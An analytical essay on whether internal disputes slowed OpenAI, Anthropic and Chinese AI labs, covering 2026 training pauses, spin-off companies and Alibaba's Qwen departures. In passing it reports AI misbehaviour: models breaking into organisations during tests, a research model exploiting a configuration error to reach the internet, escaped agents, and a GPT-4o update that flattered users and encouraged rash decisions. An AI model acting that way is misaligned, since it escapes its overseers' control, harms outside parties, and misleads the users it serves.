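| May to December 2024 | Many safety researchers leave; Murati resigns | 13.9 | 24 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Dispute over the nonprofit's control of the company | 7.3 | 11 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | Hugging Face attack; first training pauses | 17.0 | 16 |

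The first row is weak evidence that conflict slows a lab. Eight of its fourteen months came before the board fired Altman, and OpenAI designed GPT-4o largely to be faster, cheaper and better at voice conversations, which the index hardly measures. Other labs were also improving slowly then. Epoch found that the best score from any lab rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so the slow progress probably had a cause other than OpenAI's internal conflict.

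A model takes months to develop, so damage from the crisis of November 2023 would mostly have appeared in the models of 2024, when OpenAI's scores rose fastest. A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Within days of Altman's dismissal, reporters were describing a project called Q*, which seems to have been an early version of the reasoning method behind o1. OpenAI might have released o1 sooner without the crisis and the resignations, though nobody knows what it would have done.

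The scores also fit another explanation. If many of the people who wanted more caution left OpenAI in 2024, the company may have sped up because they had lost the argument. In that case, the conflict could have slowed the company while it lasted.

A comparison with rivals is a little less favourable to OpenAI. Other companies took about a year to match GPT-4, and by late 2026, according to Amodei, only a few months separated the leading American labs. OpenAI therefore lost most of its lead during the years when its disputes were the most public in the industry. Conflict may have contributed, but so could the huge sums Google and Anthropic spent on catching up, and following a competitor is usually easier than going first.

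### The pauses of 2026

The cause of slow progress is hard to identify, but a lab that stops work usually gives a date and a reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped in the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the main source for the autumn, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises it. Anthropic announced its pauses in its own posts.

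| Lab and dates | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from mid-July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Time to check safeguards and behaviour on smaller runs |
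| Anthropic, several weeks, announced 31 August | Its riskier RL environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) and outside hacking tests | Improvements to alignment and security |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security |

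None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's August pause, the company continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. Anthropic kept releasing products. According to Tech Trenches, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

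In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A month before the disclosure, Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

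OpenAI used the eleven-day training halt in September partly to attack its own defences. Teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt therefore led to some security work that might not have happened otherwise.

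### What the pauses cost in index points

The index gives a rough idea of how much progress a pause can cost. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, two weeks of complete standstill would cost

15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points

That is barely larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch has given o1 142.3 points in one edition of its tables and 142.7 in another. On the same assumption, OpenAI's eleven days in September would set it back about 0.5 points, and Anthropic's six weeks would set it back about 1.7. Even if OpenAI had wanted to start its largest RL run the day after the Hugging Face attack ended, the delay until 28 August would have set it back just under 2 points, compared with the 17 it gained from GPT-5 to Astra.

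The calculation probably overstates the lost progress because it assumes that all progress stopped, but it could also understate it because restarting takes time. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many training and testing jobs for Astra would stay on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a week's delay now loses more points than it did in 2024.

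A small loss of progress can still matter a lot to a company's position. At the same rate, a three-month lead is worth about 3.75 points, and a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, can therefore reasonably call the delay "very substantial" even though it would barely show on a chart of the whole industry's progress. If one lab pauses while its competitors continue, the pause mainly affects which lab leads.

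A lab can hold back a finished model for longer than any of these pauses lasted. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their models while customers waited about four months.

### Did disagreement cause the pauses?

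Most of the pauses followed incidents, which can lead a lab to pause even when its staff agree. A company with no safety researchers would still have good reason to halt a system that had just hacked another business. Attributing a pause to conflicting goals requires some evidence that a disagreement affected the decision.

OpenAI's official statements give no sign that internal conflict slowed its work. In August it said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The September halt also had a specific cause. But companies rarely describe their internal arguments in announcements, so the statements are only weak evidence that conflict played no part.

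Reporters found hints of staff pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the Hugging Face attack had changed how the labs thought about building larger models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were very worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first believed. But Shipper doesn't work at a lab, and researchers can be worried without being in a dispute with executives. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) links Altman's September offer to slow down alongside rivals to resignations and public warnings as well as to the incidents. However, Altman was discussing a joint pause, which never happened.

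OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a victory for staff. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Still, no public account describes an executive who wanted to release it anyway. If executives agreed with the researchers, the lab's safety process worked and there may have been no conflict.

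Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best candidate for a pause caused by people's goals, because the company says that no incident prompted it. But it is a poor example of conflict, since the chief executive and his safety researchers both wanted to go more slowly. Two months before the delay was due to start, Amodei had written in bold type that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. The likeliest opponents were people responsible for sales and investors, and none of them has publicly described an argument about it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, so investors may not have minded, although Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes also had to buy the shares that day.

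A lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents involving escaped agents. The state alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general is trying to win a case, so his allegation proves little by itself. But Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and this one could uncover messages showing who wanted to pause in July and August, who objected, and how long they argued.

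### What labs build instead

Safety concerns have probably changed the labs' work more than they have reduced it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, or roughly one extra computer for every five. The company was also short of capacity for customers. Siddiqui reported that in September, when Astra was straining its systems, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

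Anthropic has moved people as well as computers. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models), now work on alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are joining, so the total is probably about 150. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and is replacing outside software with its own.

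These transfers could slow the next model more than a six-week delay would, since engineers who are moved can't also improve its training. How much they slow it depends on what the engineers would have done otherwise. But some of their security work may help the company train models faster later, because a lab that loses control of its agents has to stop.

Before adopting an important new technique, Anthropic is also checking whether people can monitor a model that uses it. Before OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted labs to do something similar. If Anthropic rejected a more powerful design because nobody could read the model's reasoning, that would be strong evidence that safety concerns had changed what a lab built. To attribute the choice to conflict, outsiders would also need to know that some people at the company had wanted the design.

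### The flattering update to GPT-4o

One well-documented dispute affected a model's quality. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users. The model praised bad ideas, fuelled users' anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began removing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

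OpenAI trained GPT-4o with rewards based on several measures of a good answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. An honest answer earns 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are:

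honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.62. At 0.4, the scores are 0.60 and 0.66, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve the launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable data from users. It later admitted this was "the wrong call".

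In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had noticed the flattery before the release and had set up an internal channel to discuss it. The newspaper also reported that people who used this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The dispute was partly technical, because both sides wanted a good model and disagreed about which evidence to trust. But a company that earns money when people keep coming back has a reason to trust data showing that they do.

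OpenAI then changed its rules. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could stop a launch even if the data looked good, and that it would test for flattery, give more weight to testers who talk to the model, and try some updates on volunteers first. In August 2025 it reported that, in its own test, GPT-5 gave flattering replies to fewer than 6% of prompts written to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Many users complained when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and within days it gave paying customers access to the old model again.

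The episode supports the view that disagreement can improve decisions, but only if executives act on it. The testers had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the numbers, and listening to them might have delayed one update by a week or two. The episode doesn't show how often testers are right, because a company has to explain why it ignored a warning when a launch goes badly, whereas mistaken warnings about good models are soon forgotten. OpenAI could measure how often testers are right by recording every doubt before a launch and checking later which ones were justified.

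### Companies founded by people who left

Internal conflict can speed up AI development when people on the losing side start their own companies. The clearest example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, a split over safety helped bring forward the product that set off the present race. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's influence on other labs makes up for it.

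Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he lost his fight for control of OpenAI. He said he wanted an AI that would seek the truth, and accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct. With his money and his interest in AI, he might well have started a lab even if he had left on good terms.

The companies founded since then are less connected to internal conflict than their founders' histories suggest. When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised it would have "one goal and one product" and said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

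Sutskever didn't name his dispute with Altman as a reason for leaving, but he probably would have had to leave anyway after voting to dismiss him. His new company is also an attempt to avoid conflicting goals, since it has no product staff for the safety researchers to argue with. It raised $3 billion within a year of its founding but had released no model by the end of 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether having a single goal made it faster. By then, Gross had left to join Meta.

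Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, saying that she wanted time and space for her "own exploration". Her part in Sutskever's memo against Altman suggests that she had complaints, but she didn't give them as her reason for leaving. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. One of them, John Schulman, had left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not why he left. Another, Barret Zoph, had called his departure a personal decision about his career.

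Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open-weight models that other companies have trained, so the company didn't at first compete directly with the frontier labs. In January 2026 it announced that it had parted ways with Zoph, who returned to OpenAI with two colleagues.

Some of these companies would probably have been founded without any conflict. Investors were offering well-known researchers billions of dollars, and people who had no quarrel with OpenAI also left to start companies. Liam Fedus, a vice president of research, resigned in March 2025 to use AI in materials science, and said OpenAI planned to invest in his company. LeCun left Meta after a disagreement mostly about technique, and his new company is developing models of the physical world instead of language models.

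Conflict therefore probably helped to create Anthropic and possibly xAI, both of which build frontier models. By the end of 2025, neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had done so publicly. The 2024 disputes at OpenAI may have helped Anthropic, an existing competitor, more than they helped new companies, since both Leike and Schulman went there, although Schulman stayed only about six months. Such moves may have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, but they speed up the industry only if researchers achieve more at the new company than they would have at the old one.

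## Whether Chinese developers are less divided

Some people who follow Chinese AI think developers there already get much of the benefit that Ilya Sutskever wanted from giving Safe Superintelligence a single goal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers live by selling access to their models.
2. Their staff share that aim and leave questions about AI's effects on society to the state.
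3. They therefore quarrel less than staff at American labs.
4. They therefore make faster progress with the money and computers they have.

The argument combines remarks by several observers, none of whom makes all of it. Nathan Lambert, who comes closest, thinks smaller egos and less "philosophical chatter" help Chinese researchers build models, but he doesn't claim that their employers depend on selling access for their income.

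### A nine-day tour of the labs

Much of the evidence about how Chinese researchers think comes from one trip. In late April 2026 a group of writers and researchers, mostly American and British, began a nine-day tour of AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Lambert stopped first at Alibaba's Beijing campus. In the next 36 hours he visited Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan, the start-up 01.ai and Tsinghua University.

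Lambert writes in Interconnects that students made up a large share of the main contributors at every lab, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. He found the students willing to do dull work that improved the model. Many researchers said the business side wasn't their problem. His questions about long-term risks or how models should behave seemed to confuse them, as if these had nothing to do with the job.

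He first put this down to the researchers' "extreme humility". On 7 May he published a correction saying that the system they grew up in had also shaped the habit, because it doesn't encourage debate about how to organise society. Humility may mean fewer quarrels over whose idea goes into a model, but researchers who have learned to avoid political subjects may still disagree about them.

Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, estimates in his newsletter Interconnected that he spoke to researchers from about 85% of China's leading labs. They told the group that AI should be safe and that their government could and should make sure of it. Xu's explanation is that Americans who worry about AI can lobby legislators or speak on podcasts, but ordinary Chinese researchers have no similar way to influence policy, "so why waste your time and energy?"

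Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, thinks temperament has little to do with it. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), she argues that Chinese society settled who defines the future long before anyone built these models. The state decides what AI is for and the companies build it. Researchers at different labs gave her almost the same modest answer about their ambitions, that they wanted AI to replace them. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say" to foreigners who may write it down. But the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they aim to build AGI.

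According to Xu, researchers don't spend time on social questions because they can't affect the answers, which implies that a lab really has less to argue about. Wang's explanation doesn't imply this, because the researchers it describes may have opinions that they keep to themselves.

China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, on the Lingua Sinica site, includes a warning from a British researcher on the tour that the hosts were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". It adds that the visitors generally met only a few people at each company. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed person who had met the group and saw the visit as a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

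One reader of Lambert's article in Interconnects, who claimed to work at one of the labs he named, commented that "Tribalism between Chinese labs is real" and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. The comment is anonymous and unverified. Both the comment and Lambert's own remark that Chinese researchers speak of their competitors with respect concern relations between companies, which can be good even when a company is divided internally.

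The four travellers' accounts mostly agree on what the researchers said, but they describe many of the same meetings. Four separate visits, some unannounced, would be much better evidence.

### How Chinese developers make money

Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of frontier models, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses show that they then depended little on selling access to their models through a programming interface (API).

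Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025. It earned 85% of this by installing models on customers' own computers and 15% from cloud services, including access to its models. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. It earned 71% of this from consumer apps, such as a video generator and an app for chatting with fictional characters, and 29% from access to its models and other services for businesses.

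| Developer | Main source of money | Place of model access |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Models installed on customers' computers | At most 15% of revenue in early 2025 |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps | At most 29% of revenue in 2025 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | One of many cloud services |
| ByteDance | Advertising and online shopping | Sold through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine |
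| DeepSeek | Its parent company and investors, including a state fund | Sold cheaply, with no conventional business model |

Access may now bring in a larger share of revenue. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report hearing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese customers paid for video generation but little for text models, so the labs were relying on foreign demand for growth. That makes the first step of the argument more plausible for start-ups than it was a year earlier.

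It fits the larger companies badly. In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026), a person close to Alibaba Cloud says that Alibaba expects models to become basic infrastructure and plans to make its money from computing power. Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba had 27%. Lambert found that Meituan and Xiaomi build models mainly to control the technology in their own products.

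DeepSeek is the hardest developer to fit into the argument. It began inside a hedge fund, and Graylin and colleagues say its value now rests on its fame as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. Wang reports that the lead investor in the funding round that valued it at $50 billion was a fund China created to finance chipmaking.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which lets other companies sell access to the models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most leading Chinese labs offer access to their best models at much lower prices than American labs.

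Releasing a model's weights for free can cause trouble inside a company because other companies can then undercut its prices. Suppose a model costs $50 million to train and customers will buy 100 trillion tokens of access over its life. Training then adds $0.50 to the cost of each million tokens. If running the model costs another $0.40 per million, the developer has to charge $0.90 to break even. A cloud company that downloads the weights for free can make a profit at $0.60.

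Free release can still benefit the developer if it brings in cloud customers or useful feedback. AI Proem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race* describes openness as a pragmatic business response to scarce chips, capital and distribution. But researchers and managers can still disagree about it, because wide use of a model builds a researcher's reputation, while a manager with a revenue target would prefer that users pay.

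Xu saw companies dividing over open release. Some, under more financial pressure, wanted to stop publishing models above about a trillion parameters and charge for access instead, since hardly anyone can run such a model at home. Others, which tended to belong to conglomerates with plenty of other income, treated open release almost as a religion. The need to sell access can therefore cause disagreement as well as prevent it.

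Researchers can be indifferent to the business side partly because other people handle it. Epoch AI counted Chinese start-ups' advertisements for jobs that involve finding customers and selling to them. Most of these jobs at Z.ai were in sales to businesses, and most at MiniMax and Moonshot were in marketing. So the start-ups employ product staff, whom Lambert would mostly have missed in his technical conversations.

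### Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba

The best-documented quarrel at a Chinese developer became public a few weeks before the tour. Early on 4 March 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, announced on X that he was stepping down. Under Lin, Qwen had become the most downloaded open model family in the world, with more than a billion downloads. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of its training, left too. Hui Binyuan, who led its coding model, had left for Meta in January.

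Lin's post gave no reason. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who talked to two Chinese outlets, LatePost and 36Kr. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026) includes translations of the outlets' reports, which describe at least three disputes.

One disagreement was about how to organise the work. Lin wanted the people responsible for pretraining, later training and computing infrastructure to work more closely together. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba unit that contained his team, planned to split the team by function and merge the pieces with other teams. The disagreement was partly technical, since experience could show which structure produces better models. It was also about power, because the change would have left Lin with fewer people to manage.

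Another was a rivalry that Alibaba had encouraged. Lu's source says the company uses a "racehorse" system, in which several teams compete on the same important project. Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor who reported to the same boss, and Zhou Hao, a researcher newly hired from Google DeepMind, looked likely to be Lin's next rival. Qwen had also begun to make image and speech models, as other Tongyi teams already did. Duplicate work lets executives compare teams, but the company pays for the work twice, and each team has good reason to hide its problems from the others.

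The third was a conflict over goals. Lin's team had built its reputation on open models. Alibaba wanted to sell cloud services and create a popular app, and some people inside the company asked whether giving models away was reducing sales of access. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) also reported that the company was trying to measure this. Some executives called the team's newly released Qwen 3.5 a "half-finished product".

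Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) suggests that Qwen's success raised Alibaba's expectations. Qwen started as a side project for which downloads were enough. By 2026 Alibaba wanted it to make money, and had spent 3 billion yuan promoting the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year without matching ByteDance's Doubao. Computers that serve the app's users are also unavailable for research.

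Lin and his superiors may not have disagreed about openness. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), insiders believe that Zhou Jingren, the head of Tongyi Lab, set the open-source strategy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised to continue that strategy the day after Lin's announcement.

Wu and other executives met the staff on the afternoon of 4 March. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that employees asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen did not have enough. Zhou Jingren blamed "several historical factors". OpenAI's Superalignment team had made a similar complaint, but Qwen's researchers were building their company's most important model.

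The executives told staff that the reorganisation was an expansion and had nothing to do with internal politics. The head of personnel admitted that they had explained it badly. The executives had reason to play down a quarrel in front of a team that might resign, and the unnamed employees had reason to defend Lin. But both sides agreed that computing power was scarce and that the reorganisation had upset people.

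None of the reported disputes was about catastrophic risk, any more than Meta's quarrels over Llama were.

One company's crisis doesn't show that Chinese labs quarrel as much as American ones. Alibaba is an old and very large business, so it may be more like Meta than like Moonshot or DeepSeek. But size can't be the whole explanation. According to Cheng, the core Qwen team had slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent reportedly had close to 2,000.

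The consequences also resembled American ones. Wu set up and led a task force to oversee the models, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Dina (2026) reported in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* that Lin started a competitor, Pragmatik Labs, in August with money from Tencent and a Shanghai state fund. By November it was worth $5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

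Alibaba did promote one of the people who had spoken up. Liu Dayiheng, who represented the staff at the March meeting, later became head of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. They said his appointment made the leadership clearer after several rounds of reorganisation.

### Who works on catastrophic risk in China

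Many Chinese researchers study catastrophic risk, but few of them seem to work for the companies that sell models. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, describes a network of institutes. The government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and has built tools for testing other developers' models. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic and even existential risks.

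A database kept by Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in China, lists a couple of Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). Some of the papers examine whether models can copy themselves, and others whether models behave better when they recognise a safety test. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, doesn't name the people he met in China, and Anthropic sponsors the programme, but readers can check the papers themselves.

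Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, gave the field its best-known principle in 2024. He said AI's capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line":

change in safety = change in capability

The line is a sensible aim, but labs can't yet follow it as a rule because capability and safety have no common unit. Changing the scale of either score can move a model above or below the line. Labenz thinks China is currently well below it, and says people in the field there don't much dispute this.

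Inside the companies, safety gets less attention. Graylin found that Chinese labs mostly treat it as regulatory compliance. Technicians at Moonshot told the spring visitors that safety research was "overrated" and that a company so short of computers had little reason to study superintelligence. At another company, however, a developer said the hardest part of training agents was stopping them from hacking websites. That team had written its own safety framework, drawing on METR's work.

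Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul never published the frameworks they had promised. Labenz's best guess is that companies and officials both see standards as the government's job. If he is right, a Chinese researcher who wants to stop a release has no company policy to cite against colleagues who want to launch.

Keeping researchers who study catastrophic risks in universities and institutes probably reduces conflict inside a company. But the people who know most about a danger may then be absent when executives choose a release date. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand to see a company's model before launch, or that the laboratory's findings affect official approval.

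The safety of the finished models suggests that a lab with few internal arguments about catastrophe, in either country, may save time partly by leaving protective work undone. According to Labenz, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI finds the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, those on Google's and xAI's easier, and those on Chinese models easier still. Labenz says that without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the reported difference between American and Chinese developers would disappear.

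### The state's demands on developers

A company that leaves social questions to the state still has to deal with politics. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews AI services before the public can use them, first in the company's province and then nationally. Labenz says some developers deal with the CAC every week or even every day. In 2023 the government kept companies from launching chatbots for roughly six months while it wrote its standards, a longer delay than any American lab's training pause in 2026.

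Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of what people can read. Developers therefore have to make models useful while keeping them away from forbidden subjects. In his own tests, the British visitor found models from Z.ai and Moonshot more willing to discuss China's human rights record than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He thinks DeepSeek became stricter after the country's leaders endorsed it, but calls this a hypothesis that needs more research.

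Officials also want developers to use Chinese chips. One founder told Wang that his company was required to buy Huawei's but didn't use them. People at other labs told Lambert that Huawei chips were good for running finished models, though everyone wanted more of Nvidia's for training. Wang had also read that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model because it was moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If so, national policy slowed China's most respected lab in a way its researchers probably wouldn't have chosen.

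Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, according to Graylin, but companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can be a liability there. Just before the tour, regulators also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents.

The rules for open models could change next. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering restrictions on exporting advanced AI models. Lab leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. He suggests that the labs hadn't heard about the proposal, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the proposal was narrower than it sounded.

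American labs have fought their government in court and in the press. Chinese developers face many of the same pressures but deal with them in private, so outsiders can easily mistake their obedience for a lack of conflict.

### Do Chinese labs progress faster for their means?

Chinese models usually match American ones after a delay, which Lambert puts at three to nine months. Wang cites Epoch AI's rough estimate of seven months. Epoch has also estimated that the best open models, from any country, are about four months behind the best closed ones.

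If Chinese labs always reach a given level seven months after American ones, both are improving at the same speed, and the delay would shrink only if Chinese labs were improving faster. The USCC found that the delay shrank dramatically in 2025, but Wang suspected in spring 2026 that it was growing again.

The claim therefore depends on how many fewer resources the Chinese labs have. Alvin Wang Graylin said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Americans were spending over a trillion dollars a year on something for which the Chinese spent $50 billion to $80 billion, and that the Chinese were coming within about 2%. The spending ratio is at least 12 to 1. But much of the American money pays for data centres that will serve customers for years, and models that differ by 2% on an easy test may differ much more on difficult tasks.

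Chinese developers also get more for their money, for reasons unrelated to whether colleagues agree. Fortune (2026) reports that AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year, far less than engineers in America, and that data centres there get cheaper electricity, discounted land and local subsidies.

By a rough calculation, ending internal disputes would raise an American lab's output by about 11% (1/0.9) if they waste a tenth of its work, and would double it if they waste half. Neither gain comes close to offsetting a twelvefold difference in spending. Disputes could do more damage if they led a lab to train the wrong model, but they would have to ruin most of its work to offset that difference.

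Following a leader saves far more computing. If an American lab tries ten training techniques and only one works, a competitor that learns which one can repeat the result with one or two experiments, using perhaps a fifth as much computing for that step. Lambert calls Chinese companies "perfect fast-followers". DeepSeek's founder has said he decided to hire researchers for language models only after ChatGPT became popular.

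Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation and access to advanced chips help Chinese labs keep up, and it wants the US government to restrict both. Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit from the restrictions. Still, Lambert found that Chinese developers were obsessed with Claude and used it to write software, even though Claude is nominally banned in China.

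The shortage of chips has the opposite effect. People at the Shanghai conference said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones and that labs still trained their leading models mostly on Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Researchers at one Chinese company were astonished when Xu's group told them roughly how many processors OpenAI had per researcher.

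Xu heard that some labs use three-fifths of their processors for research and one-fifth each for pretraining and later training. They test many ideas with little compute because they have too few processors to waste on a failed large run. The shortage may also give staff more reason to quarrel, as at Qwen, since every experiment takes processors from another.

At least three things therefore affect how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Imitation shortens the delay, the chip shortage lengthens it, and agreement among staff may shorten it slightly. Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be a better test of whether agreement helps, because they face similar chip limits and can copy the same leaders. The argument would have real support if labs with few disputes consistently improved faster than Alibaba with the same computing power.

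There is a hint of this in the months before Lin left, when models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai were challenging Qwen on public tests, according to Recode China AI. But those companies may also have had better ideas or concentrated on fewer products. Within a day of Lin's announcement, an investor told 36Kr that losing his group could delay Qwen by six months to a year, though this was a guess.

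### Agreement, silence or decisions made elsewhere

Chinese researchers may seldom argue about AI's dangers because they agree, because they are afraid to speak, or because someone else decides.

Many Chinese developers plausibly do agree with one another. They are young, busy and often new to the field, and the Moonshot technicians didn't sound afraid when they dismissed safety research in front of foreigners. One technician said he worried more about jobs than about extinction, so he had at least thought about the question. Companies that hire engineers straight from doctoral programmes, and have no movement like effective altruism to send them recruits who worry about AI risk, would end up with fewer people who want to slow down.

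There are also good reasons to stay quiet. On 27 November 2026 the Qwen team denied a report that Zhou Hao had left and said it would sue the online publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). A company may reasonably object to a false story, but the threat could also discourage accurate reporting. When Lin's predecessor, Zhou Chang, went to ByteDance in 2024, Alibaba took him to arbitration under a non-compete agreement, Caixin Global (2026) reports. California doesn't enforce such agreements, which helps explain how Jan Leike could move so quickly from OpenAI to Anthropic.

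Fear can't explain everything, because Qwen's staff questioned their chief executive about computers and hiring, and 36Kr had the details the same day. If many of them had thought a model was dangerous, some of that would probably have leaked too, unless they regarded the subject as much riskier than complaining about resources or a manager's reorganisation. That is plausible, since calling a model dangerous could suggest that the state has misjudged a technology it is promoting.

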